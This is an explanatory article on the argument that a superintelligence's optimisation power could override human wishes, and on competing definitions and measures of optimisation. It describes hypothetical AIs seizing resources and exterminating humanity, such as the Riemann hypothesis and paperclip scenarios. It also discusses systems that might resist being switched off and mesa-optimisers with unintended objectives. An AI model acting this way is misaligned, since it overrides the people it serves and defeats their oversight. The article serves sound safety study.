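# Would a superintelligence's optimisation power override what humans want for the future?

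## The claim and where its terms come from

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system much better than any human at nearly all cognitive work, from scientific research to planning and persuasion. People have argued for more than twenty years about what would happen if such a system pursued a single top-level goal. One well-known answer is that the future would come to depend almost entirely on that goal. On this view, humans would get what they want if the goal included it, but otherwise their wishes would make little difference, however many people held them.

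The claim leans on the idea of optimisation. An optimisation process, or optimiser, is a process that reliably brings about outcomes that stand high in some ordering (the formal definitions differ). Its optimisation power is how strongly it concentrates outcomes towards the top of that ordering. In these terms the claim takes four steps:

1. The superintelligence is an optimiser with a definite target.
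2. Its optimisation power far exceeds that of humans.
3. Its target conflicts with what humans want.
4. Nothing else stops it.

The claim holds only if all four steps do, and each can fail while the other three hold. A very capable system might have no lasting target and just answer questions as they come. It might have a target but be too weak to prevail against several billion people with their governments and computers. It might be overwhelmingly powerful but aim at something people also want, in which case it would determine the future without overriding anyone. Or it might be stopped by an equally strong system or a working off switch.

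The claim is also conditional rather than a forecast. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) makes this point about a more drastic hypothesis, that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, ends in human extinction. That hypothesis describes only the extreme case, and leaves open whether optimisation will in fact kill everyone and how much optimisation it would take. The four steps likewise leave open whether people will lose their say over the future and how much optimisation that would take. Their conclusion is also milder, since people can lose that say and go on living.

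This way of thinking is still in use. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find it in one of three meanings researchers give to "AI alignment". Under this meaning, which they call takeover avoidance, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Under the other two, an aligned system either reliably does what people want of it or avoids making bad social trends worse. These priorities can conflict. A model that makes fewer factual errors is better aligned in the sense of reliability, but someone worried about takeover may object to the improvement because it makes the system more competent without making its target any safer.

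The strength of the premise about power depends on what "superintelligence" means. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) applies the word to any optimiser, or group of optimisers, with more general optimisation power than humanity. This makes the premise true by definition, and the open question is whether anything will ever qualify. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a study of how to build AI that benefits people, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) defines superintelligence as ability far beyond that of humans. He separates a weak form, human thought at much higher speed, from a strong form, with a gap like that between a human and a chimpanzee. A system could outthink every individual human in either sense and still be less powerful than humanity acting together.

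### Supergoals, subgoals and rankings

*Creating Friendly AI* also supplied the vocabulary for a system's "top-level" goal. A system pursues a supergoal for its own sake, and a subgoal only because it expects the subgoal to help achieve another goal. Opening the car door is a subgoal of getting into the car, which is a subgoal of driving to work, and so on up to earning money or some further goal. Yudkowsky also uses the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, which judged positions partly by counting pieces, even though pieces matter in chess only as a means to the supergoal of winning.

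He works through the arithmetic for a simple choice. Suppose a system rates option A at 23.75 and the absence of A at 8.94. It chooses A, and the difference, 14.81, is the value it places on bringing A about. If some event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, the system values E at 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If one of A's expected results then becomes less attractive, so that A drops to 19, the difference shrinks to 10.06 and the value of E falls to 8.35, although E itself has not changed. The system uses its predictions to derive the value of means from the value of ends, so a change in those predictions also changes which means it values. For example, a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

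Subgoals can therefore change from moment to moment while the supergoal stays the same. Yudkowsky argues that, in principle, a system with enough computing power could do without subgoals and score every action directly by how far it serves the supergoal.

The distinction also explains how a goal that doesn't mention people could harm them. In a scenario that Yudkowsky remembers hearing from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Getting more computing hardware is a subgoal of solving the problem, so the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into hardware. It has nothing against humanity but exterminates it in the process, because people are also made of matter.

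Solving a problem is an all-or-nothing goal, but most of what anyone cares about comes in degrees. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, so it also measures how much better one outcome is than another. Someone may rank a week in the mountains above a week at home, and a week at home above a week in hospital. The ranking alone does not determine whether they would give up the week at home for an even chance of mountains or hospital. If the utilities are 10, 8 and 0, the gamble is worth 5 on average, which is less than 8, so they stay at home. Yudkowsky's figures for A and E are utilities of this kind, so he can multiply them by probabilities.

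People don't fit this picture well. *Creating Friendly AI* finds no single level in the human mind where the supergoals sit. They might be a person's considered philosophy, their emotions, or pleasure and pain, depending on how one looks at it. Three years later, in *Re: Collective Volition*, a message to SL4, a mailing list on advanced AI and the far future, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote, "Humans aren't expected utility maximizers." (Expected utility is the probability-weighted average used in the holiday example.) The four-step claim therefore involves a system with a clean ranking and several billion people whose wishes form no such ranking. Anyone asking whether the system would override those wishes first has to specify which wishes they mean.

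### Fred's two boxes

In an example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the person he asks knows the diamond is in box B.

Giving Fred box A would honour his request but fail him. Yudkowsky says Fred would be disappointed when he opened it and would wish he had picked the other box. He adds that Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and would have asked for box B if he had known the diamond was there. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he asks for box A. A person's volition is what they would want if their mistaken beliefs were corrected.

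This means a system could override either a person's words or his volition. A system that gave Fred box B would go against his words but serve his volition, and few people would call that domination. A system could also follow his words and go against his volition. Yudkowsky imagines a genie that warns Fred his wish is dangerous, then grants it anyway because Fred tells it to stop arguing. He sees little moral difference between killing someone that way and shooting them.

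Most questions about the future are harder than the one about the diamond. Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asks what Fred's volition would be about the code of a benevolent AI. Fred would need years of education to answer, and today's Fred might not recognise the person who answered. Yet some of his volition is clear. He would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

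The claim to be acting on Fred's behalf weakens as the corrections go further. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should stop at the point where Fred would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that, because people guess badly at what others would want and are too inclined to meddle for the others' own good. He thought a superintelligence could be trusted with more, and proposed giving it the extrapolated volition of humankind as its goal. For the four-step claim, a conflict with volition matters most, because explaining things to people will not resolve a clash between a system's target and what they would want after every mistake had been corrected. Better information might resolve a clash that is only with what they ask for.

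### A new name for the machine

Yudkowsky opens *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* by warning that, although he uses the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "superintelligence", "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. Around the same time, he called the proposed system an "ultrapowerful superintelligent recursively self-improving optimization process" in a notice about the essay, published as Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004).

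In 2001 Yudkowsky defined a goal as a piece of mental imagery inside an intelligent mind, so there could be no goal without a mind. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how he came to drop that requirement. He had been treating human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, because one can look ahead and the other can't. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story around a device that neither thought nor evolved. The device was a physical effect that reached backwards in time. A certain outcome had to happen, so whatever led to it had to happen too. He looked for what these three cases, only one of them a mind, had in common, and concluded that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

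The change of name was meant to remove the assumption of a human-like mind. Yudkowsky writes that "goal" is a word from human psychology, and that it makes readers picture something that *wants*. They can easily go on to ask whether the machine would be wise enough to judge between its goals, or would realise that its programmers had meant something else. These questions don't apply to the device in the story, because it has no point of view from which to reconsider anything.

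Others adopted the phrase for the same reason. Zack_M_Davis, Grognor and greenrd recommend it in *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, because "artificial intelligence" can have anthropomorphic connotations, and because a device with no feelings and nothing human about it could still drastically affect the future. One LessWrong commenter described a conversation he kept having. When the other person said that a smart enough machine could surely tell right from wrong, he would ask them to forget the word "intelligence" and picture a machine that runs through every available action and mechanically picks the one that yields the most paperclips. They would object that such a machine was not truly intelligent, and he would reply that it could still turn the world into a paperclip factory.

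The philosophical thesis behind his reply, which Bostrom (2012) defends in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Renaming the machine removes one reason to doubt this thesis, a reason based only on the ordinary meaning of a word, but does not show that the thesis is true.

### Who prevails when goals conflict

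A few months after Yudkowsky's essay, Michael Wilson (2004) described the competitive side of the claim in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, a message to the SL4 list on 1 October. He was replying to Jeff Medina, who thought that a puzzle about what matters morally would disappear when examined. Wilson disagreed. He wrote that morality exists because agents that seek goals can have conflicting goals, and that its purpose is to determine whose will takes priority. Without morality, he argued, physics decides, and "whichever process has more relevant resources wins". He saw morality as a different rule for settling whose will takes priority, which could be put into effect through external mechanisms or through additional goals inside the agents.

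Those two ways correspond to two of the places where the four-step claim can fail. An effective external mechanism, such as an enforced law, stops the system. An additional internal goal, such as concern for other people's wishes, removes or reduces the conflict between the system's target and what those people want. Without either, the outcome depends only on which side has more power, which is the situation the claim describes.

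Wilson asserts his baseline without arguing for it, and much depends on which resources count as "relevant", since a grandmaster's skill, for example, is no use in a flood. A defender of the claim would have to show which resources would be relevant in a contest between a superintelligence and humanity. Wilson also allows that one could construct a morality from game theory alone, based on how agents with different aims would deal with one another strategically. If so, some restraint might benefit even an agent with no concern for others. He adds that humans generally want more from a morality than that.

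### Does the name assume the conclusion?

Even on LessWrong, some readers objected to the phrase "really powerful optimization process". They did so mainly in the comments under *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a post that asked for the strongest arguments for or against the thesis Bostrom defends. One commenter compared using the phrase to settling what the Moon is made of by renaming it the Giant Heavenly Gouda Ball. Calling a future AI a powerful optimisation process assumes that it pushes the world towards some result, which was the point in dispute.

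Another commenter put more detail into the complaint. "Optimisation" suggests a purpose, and a strong effect on the surroundings. Take the description "a process that modifies its environment to more effectively achieve a pre-determined result", which had come up in the exchange. Hardly anything that people call intelligent answers to it. Evolution has no result fixed in advance, and neither does mankind, as one could have learned by asking the ancient Egyptians what they were all working towards. Software that improves the shape of an aircraft wing does its work inside a simulator and leaves the world outside alone. On the other side, a thermostat with a strong enough heater controls its surroundings very forcefully without being clever at all. And a system whose goals included disturbing the world as little as possible might change *less* as it grew more intelligent, because it would find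 better ways of leaving things alone. According to this commenter, the description fits only the hypothetical dangerous AI and its benevolent twin. (The person who had written it replied that it was never meant as a definition of intelligence.)

Defenders of the term "optimisation process" replied that introducing a concept does not assert that anything fits it. They added that if the term is loaded, "intelligence" is worse, because it makes people think of something human-like. They thought "powerful artificial intelligence" therefore named a narrower class than "powerful optimisation process". One defender was fairly confident that every intelligence is an optimiser but unsure whether every optimiser is an intelligence. He realised that much of what he had wanted to say about intelligences was something he believed about optimisers.

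The part he was confident of is also open to doubt. In the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader called Roko objected that some minds are not optimisation processes in Yudkowsky's sense, and gave his own mind as an example. Yudkowsky agreed that not everything in a mind works by optimisation, and that humans in particular are "hacks".

The critics are right that calling an AI system an optimiser does not establish that it has a target out in the world. That depends on how the system works. But the older word also biases the argument, in the opposite direction. It encourages people to assume that a machine clever enough to take control would be wise enough not to misuse it, and so to dismiss the conflict with human wishes before examining it. The assumption in "optimisation process" is easier to notice, because it appears at the start of the argument as a premise that anyone can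 deny.

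## What makes something an optimisation process

Whether a system counts as an optimiser depends on the definition. *Defining optimization* (2026), a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, reports that no formal definition is generally accepted and that people tend to feel they know optimisation when they see it. Three informal definitions are in common use. The first is based on the result a process achieves, the second on whether the process gets back on course after a disturbance, and the third on the kind of computation that goes on inside it. A chess program is an optimiser under all three, but a tree is an optimiser under only some of them.

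### Hitting a small target

*Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) defines an optimisation process as one that hits small targets in a huge space of possibilities. The smaller the target, the more powerful the process. A Toyota Corolla, for example, contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways of arranging them would give a car. Even shuffling only the air conditioner's parts would nearly always leave the car without working air conditioning, which a driver would rank below the original. Very few arrangements rank as high as the Corolla or higher, so its designers hit a tiny target. The result need not be the best possible, since some arrangements of the same atoms would make a faster and safer car.

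"Improbable" here means improbable for a random draw, as Yudkowsky explains in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, the book version of another 2008 post. An optimisation process makes such results probable. The definition covers planning, where the space consists of possible futures, and invention, where it consists of possible designs. It also covers natural selection, which favours efficient replicators, though Yudkowsky grants that evolution, like human beings, fits only approximately because its preferences are not fully consistent. The description does not apply where preferences are circular. If gene variant A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a population that keeps cycling through the three is not moving up any ranking.

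The definition needs an ordering, and an observer who can choose the ordering afterwards can make anything look like an optimiser. A rock, for example, scores highly if the ordering ranks lying still first. To guard against this, Yudkowsky suggests that it is useful to call a process an optimiser when we can predict the outcome better from its goals than from its exact internal state. Someone playing against Deep Blue can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. There is normally no such shortcut with billiard balls, so predicting where they will stop means following every collision.

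### Getting back on course

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) begins with a short program that computes the square root of two. It repeatedly adjusts a guess, x, to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the right answer. From a first guess of 1, where the slope is −4, a step size of 0.001 takes x to 1.004, and after many more steps it settles at 1.41421. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 partway through, the slope there is 84, so the next guess is 2.916, and the program eventually returns to the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result if someone overwrote a working variable like this.

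Flint builds his definition on this property. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way. His other main example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. Moving billiard balls are not an optimising system, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

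Every basin has an edge, beyond which the system no longer moves toward its target. Flint misses the edge in his square root example. He puts every number the computer can store into the basin, but from a negative guess such as −1 the program moves toward minus the square root of two. In the example of the builders, scrambling the chamber violently enough would leave no builders to repair anything. Flint says that a system which passes the edge of its basin "dies", and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth doing so.

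He describes optimising systems along three dimensions:

- Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A self-driving car copes if someone moves it to another part of the road, but not if someone alters critical bits of its code.
- Duality is how far one can separate the part that optimises from the part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase separates cleanly into the two.
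- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target and leave it otherwise intact. Changing a few memory cells can send the vase somewhere else, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different spot in a valley.

Flint asks whether the system would still have reached its final state if someone had interfered, whereas Yudkowsky asks how unlikely that state was. Flint also treats everything involved as one system, rather than crediting the result to a mind outside it.

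### Searching for an answer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. Because this definition depends on the system's inner workings, behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is an optimiser.

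This definition separates what people optimise a system *for* from what the system itself optimises. Engineers train an image classifier to make few errors, so it has a purpose, but in general it does not search for anything when it labels a picture. The training algorithm does search, by trying out settings of the network and keeping improvements. Training might also produce a network that runs its own search, for instance by predicting the outcomes of several plans and choosing among them. There would then be two optimisers, and their objectives might differ. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below".

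Evolution provides an analogy. It selects for the spread of genes, but most organisms, including plants, only follow rules of thumb that evolution has already selected. Humans also search for ways to reach goals, and those goals differ from spreading their genes, as when people decide not to have children.

The requirement of an explicit objective is strict, and even humans may not meet it if, as Yudkowsky suspected in 2001, the human mind has no single level at which its supergoals sit. Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that push consistently towards an unsafe objective, and they assume that search is enough to produce such consistency. In a footnote, they call this assumption reasonable but concede that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

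### Six cases

The table applies the three definitions to the same six cases. Some entries come from applying a definition's wording to a new case, such as those for a tree under the result definition and for natural selection and chess under the robustness definition.

| Case | By result | By robustness | By inner search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling into a valley | Only if low positions rank high | Yes, weakly | No |
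| Bottle cap that keeps water in | No, because a simpler description is available | No | No |
| Tree | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural selection | Yes | Doubtful | Loosely |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People building a house | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the people |

The ball is an awkward case for the definition by result. It ends up at the bottom, which would be an unlikely place for a ball dropped at random, but saying it has a goal adds little to knowing that things roll downhill. Moving mechanically isn't enough to rule the ball out. In the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*, a further post by Yudkowsky from October 2008, a reader pointed out that a program could now play provably correct draughts, as mechanically as water running downhill, and concluded that the game required no optimisation power. Yudkowsky replied that this program was the most powerful optimiser possible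 for that game, and that its being deterministic was irrelevant.

Flint places the ball at the weak end of a scale. It returns to the bottom if someone moves it, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. A robot tasked with getting the ball down can lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together cope with many more disturbances. There is no sharp line between the ball alone and the ball with its robot.

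The disagreement matters more for the tree. If someone strips its leaves, moves the soil around or cuts it off at the base of the trunk, it will grow back towards full size. By Flint's definition, that is impressive optimisation. Hubinger and colleagues would call the tree a set of ready-made rules, because it doesn't compare alternatives. Both descriptions are accurate, because the tree reaches its result very reliably even though no part of it represents that result.

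Natural selection is hard to classify for different reasons. An optimising system in Flint's sense reaches a small set of end states from many starting points, but species keep changing, so such a set is difficult to name for life. Natural selection tries out candidates, as a search does, but nothing in nature represents fitness as an explicit objective. Hubinger and colleagues still treat it as an optimiser, while warning that the analogy won't hold up under intense scrutiny.

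Building a house satisfies every definition, but it is hard to say who deserves the credit. A reader told Yudkowsky that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a junkyard, a workshop and the internet, but could probably manage only a litter on a desert island. This makes it unclear how much of the optimisation power behind the vehicle would be the reader's own. Yudkowsky answered that this was one reason he spoke of optimisation *processes* as well as optimisers. Building a nuclear power station takes an economy and a history of science as well as a construction crew.

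### Bottle caps and livers

The bottle cap example comes from Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan worried that programmers might write code containing an optimiser without noticing. He wanted a definition that someone could check by reading the code, without running it.

Filan criticises a simple version of the definition by result, under which a system optimises something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system were missing or did something random. A bottle cap would then count as an optimiser of water in the bottle, because it keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate, or spill when the bottle tips over. Filan admits that Yudkowsky's own definition excludes the cap, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of it than one involving goals. But he worries that if being easy to describe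 rules out an optimiser, an AI system whose behaviour someone could work out from its code might not count either.

His second example, his liver, is too complicated to be ruled out in the same way. If it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance is far higher than it would be without a working liver. It still seems wrong to say his liver is optimising his bank balance.

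The bottle cap fails Flint's test because it never brings water back. A water molecule placed outside the bottle stays outside, so there is no wide basin from which the system moves to a small target. Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is an optimiser. The person and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system whose target is a high bank balance. The liver is necessary to that system, but that does not mean one part must be doing the optimising. He compares looking for such a part to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

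In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that the simple test can also fail to recognise an optimiser. He borrows from philosophical cases about responsibility. Suppose someone commits a murder of her own accord, but a second person would have made her do it if she had wavered. She could not have done otherwise, but she still seems responsible. Similarly, an optimiser might have a perfect backup waiting. The outcome would be just as good without the optimiser, so the optimiser would fail the test even though it produced the outcome.

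One reply to Filan's original post anticipates the robustness definition with the example of a superintelligent bottle cap that has manufacturing arms and is dedicated to staying on its bottle. It would act just like a plastic cap until someone tried to take it off.

Filan wanted a definition that would let people identify an optimiser from its mechanism. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found one.

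### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that people use "optimiser" for two different kinds of process. A selection process can try many candidates and keep the best. His example is a computer search for good settings of a neural network. The program generates and scores one candidate after another, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile can sense and steer, but it makes a single flight, and every adjustment changes what it can do next.

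This difference affects what "hitting a small target" means. With selection, the program can produce any of the alternatives, so an observer can compare them. The missile makes only one flight, so the observer has to decide what else it might have done, and may also have to guess its objective.

Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller because each move affects the game it is playing, but it chooses its moves by searching through thousands of possible continuations. Demski says using search this way is the best known way to build a very powerful controller. Such a program succeeds as a selector if it finds the best option according to its model of the world, but it still fails as a controller if that option doesn't work in the real world.

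Demski wrote partly in response to Hubinger and colleagues, whose definition covers selection but not control. He agrees that bottle caps don't have goals we need to worry about. But thermostats, plants and perhaps guided missiles fall between bottle caps and chess programs. They steer towards results without necessarily searching, and he thinks things become agent-like before search appears. An AI system of this sort might push the world strongly in a bad direction, though it would not explicitly plan a betrayal, as a system with inner search might.

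He doesn't claim to have drawn a precise line between selection and control. One proposed distinction is that only the end result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. Natural selection is a counterexample, because organisms live and die along the way. He ends by suggesting that the distinction may be more about how we analyse objects than about what kind of objects they are, and says he is probably still somewhat confused.

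### Attractors, learning and time

Flint's definition was popular with researchers but drew serious objections. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, says in a review of the essay that the definition is not especially new. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of anything that changes over time, already has the similar concept of an attractor, which is a set of states that a system moves towards from a wide range of starting points. Flint acknowledges the connection. Kosoy argues that because the idea is old, the essay's value must come from its applications, and she finds some of those poorly justified.

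Her main complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. An agent, in her sense, can steer towards an outcome in a whole class of worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The ball can't do this, since it only works in a valley. If people worried about "optimisation risks" in general, she writes, they would have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimise for infection, and runaway global warming, because it optimises for higher temperatures. The solutions to these dangers are very different from those for AI.

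Flint can partly answer this, because he never equated optimising systems with agents and treats agents as a smaller class of optimising system. When a reader asked whether a black hole placed in a galaxy would make the galaxy an optimising system, he said yes, and added that for this reason his definition was not yet a good account of agency. Dovetail's wiki page also counts attractors as optimisation and treats agents as the more interesting kind. But this concedes Kosoy's practical point, because the claim about superintelligence concerns a system that could get round obstacles nobody had foreseen, and attractors in general do not have that ability.

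Flint's system either reaches its target set or doesn't, but most goals also come in degrees. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, for example, has no particular speed as a target. Replacing the target set with an ordering of outcomes, as in Yudkowsky's definition, would allow for degrees. Flint resisted this because any behaviour fits some ordering, so even a rock would count as optimising for lying still.

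John Wentworth, another researcher in this field, objected in the comments that the definition requires time. A program could find the x that minimises x² − 6x + 10 by starting from a guess and improving it step by step, like the one that finds the square root of two. Another could use calculus, setting the slope, 2x − 6, to zero to get x = 3. This second program has no running guess to disturb and does not move gradually towards anything. Yet it seems odd to deny that it optimises, since the problem it solves does not involve time.

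One can reply that a superintelligence would have to act, and action takes time. A machine might work out its whole plan in one step, but if it then corrected its course whenever something went wrong, it would meet Flint's definition. Wentworth's example still shows that the definition can exclude the calculation behind the action. Many methods break a large problem into small ones, solve each by repeated improvement, and combine the answers in some other way. Wentworth used his example to warn that if an AI system worked like that, making each small optimiser safe would not necessarily make the whole system safe.

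### Recognising an optimiser in a superintelligence

If an optimiser is defined by its results, a superintelligence is one because of what it brings about, whether or not anyone would call it intelligent. The drawback is that the evidence consists of outcomes, and people would want to know beforehand whether a system that might take control of the future is an optimiser.

People could in principle look for inner search before they let a system act. If they found it, they would also have to find out what the search was for, since training does not guarantee that the system's objective is the one its makers intended. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learnt to look for doors or for red things, and the difference appears only when it meets a blue door. But finding no search would not show that a system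 was harmless if Demski is right that a controller can steer powerfully without search.

Under Flint's definition, we can ask which outcomes a whole system tends towards and what would prevent it from reaching them, but it is pointless to look for the part of a superintelligence that does the optimising. The relevant system might include data centres, the company that runs them and the people who carry out the superintelligence's suggestions, and there may be no "optimiser" among them to remove.

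Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this idea in a comment on the essay to restate the argument that AI is dangerous. In his version, an AI system solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the whole into an optimising system for that task's target. He argues that people will apply increasingly general systems to increasingly valuable tasks, and that the systems will cope with more kinds of disturbance, which might include people's attempts to switch them off. If so, the first step of the four-step claim (that the system is an optimiser) is not fully separate from the last (that nothing else stops it), because resisting interference is part of what makes a system a strong optimiser.

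Shah said only that the disturbances *possibly* include the off switch. He was right to be careful, because Flint's examples show that a system can be robust to some disturbances and not to others. The robot that lifts a ball over every barrier may stop if someone changes a single bit of its code, and reversing a sign in that code could make it carry the ball uphill. A superintelligence built like that robot might overcome every obstacle in the outside world and still be easy to stop or redirect for anyone with access to its memory. One built more like the tree, with no central part to break, would be much harder to stop. The definition doesn't determine which kind people would build.

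Shah also noticed that his wording would include ordinary accounting software, since the program and an accountant together reliably produce correct books. He suggested requiring that the system reach its target even when the people in it behave differently. This comes close to the claim's sense of overriding human wishes, in which people could change what they do and the future would come out the same. Flint replied by describing the favourable case, in which an AI system is added to a person who is trying to get something done. The system is helping if the target stays where it was and the two of them reach it faster or more reliably, but not if the target moves. Both men accepted that this way of talking leaves out motives, so it can't distinguish a system that is trying to help from one that merely happens to.

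## How optimisation power is measured

According to the four-step claim, a superintelligence's optimisation power would far exceed that of humans. Checking this requires a way to quantify optimisation power. Yudkowsky proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power*, and much of the later work consists of attempts to fix its faults.

### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky's measure needs a preference ordering and some way of measuring the size of the space of outcomes. If the number of outcomes is finite, counting them will do. Take the outcome that the process achieved, count the outcomes that rank at least as high, and divide by the total. The optimisation power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

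power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and a process achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share of outcomes is a quarter and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because all eight are at least as good as the worst. Each extra bit halves the share, so a score of 20 bits means that only about one outcome in a million is at least as good as the one achieved. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the shares are often extremely small. He writes that someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

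A score in bits measures how small the target is, but not how hard it is to hit. A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ reachable positions, only one of which is solved, so solving it scores about 65 bits. Yet a small program can do it quickly, and so can a child who has memorised a few sequences of moves.

A reader makes the same point with algebra in the comments under *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. Finding the y that makes x + y equal a given number takes one subtraction. Finding the true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true can be extremely hard, and no known method is fast in every case. But if y has 1,000 binary digits, and the formula has 1,000 variables and only one solution, a random guess is equally likely to solve either problem, so both answers score 1,000 bits. The measure therefore gives a desktop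 calculator the same score as a machine that could solve any such formula.

Yudkowsky had already answered a version of this objection. A reader thought that finding the highest of many peaks should count for more than climbing a single hill, even if both summits were equally small targets. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, which he wasn't trying to measure. Effort depends on who is searching, since one mind may easily solve a problem that another can't solve at all. It also depends on where one starts counting. Deep Blue's programmers only had to write the program once, but the program had to work out every game afresh.

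### The choice of default

The score also depends on how an observer divides up the possibilities. Suppose a robot tidies a room. If the observer lists only two outcomes, "tidy" and "untidy", the robot scores 1 bit. If the observer lists 1,024 arrangements of the furniture and only one of them is tidy, the robot scores 10 bits for the same work.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposals, replaces the count with a default distribution, which is the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The power is then −log₂ of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Splitting "untidy" into a thousand varieties no longer changes the score, because their total probability stays the same. But the score now depends on getting the default right. The robot scores 10 bits if the room had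 one chance in 1,024 of being tidy by default, but only 1 bit if there was an even chance that a cleaner would come by.

One commenter on the review thought that finding the right default was more or less the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the default should give tacos a lower probability in the desert. But anyone who knows this already knows which task is harder, which is close to what the measure was meant to show. The default describes what would happen without the optimiser, so knowing all about the optimiser doesn't change it. A defender of the measure made this point in reply to another reader, who worried that anyone who fully understood an optimiser would never be surprised by its results and so would have to give it a score of zero. For a superintelligence, however, the default is the future humanity would have had without it, and nobody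 can put probabilities on that with much confidence.

An ordering chosen after the outcome is known, like the one that favours the rock, can produce any score. Thirty coin flips give one of about a billion sequences, and an ordering that puts whichever sequence came up at the top gives the coin a score of 30 bits. Yudkowsky guards against this by counting the bits needed to describe the ordering. Describing this one means writing out the whole sequence, which takes about 30 bits, so the supposed goal is no simpler than the outcome it is meant to explain. He also treats a high score as evidence that an optimiser is at work, since the result would otherwise be very surprising. But a reader pointed out that if every optimiser were known to achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence *against* an optimiser, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

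An ordering without a default is enough to tell whether a system is moving up or down. Telling which of two systems is optimising more strongly typically also takes a probability measure or a utility function, as *Order-theoretic optimization* explains.

### How much better the outcome is

Armstrong objected that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI's solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and Armstrong did not think such an AI should be feared. He suggested instead measuring how far a system moves the world from the status quo, by reversing some measures he had devised for AI systems meant to have little impact.

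Readers replied that the fault in such a case lies with the problem being solved, not the measure. Suppose solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. This explains why many more bits can add little value, but it doesn't make bits a good measure of danger, because an enormous lead in bits would be worth almost nothing in a contest over a problem like this.

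The trouble comes from using a ranking, which ignores how much better one outcome is than another. In the holiday example, the utilities were 10 for the mountains, 8 for home and 0 for hospital. If all three are equally likely by default, a week at home scores 0.58 bits, because two of the three outcomes are at least that good. It would still score 0.58 bits if its utility were 1, barely above hospital.

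One possible repair is to calculate the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For the mountains that share is 10/18, which gives 0.85 bits. But a utility scale has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every figure gives 110, 108 and 100, which represent the same preferences, yet the share becomes 110/318 and the score 1.53 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore tries measuring every utility from the worst outcome. This removes the dependence on the scale, but adding a new worst outcome to the list then changes the score, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

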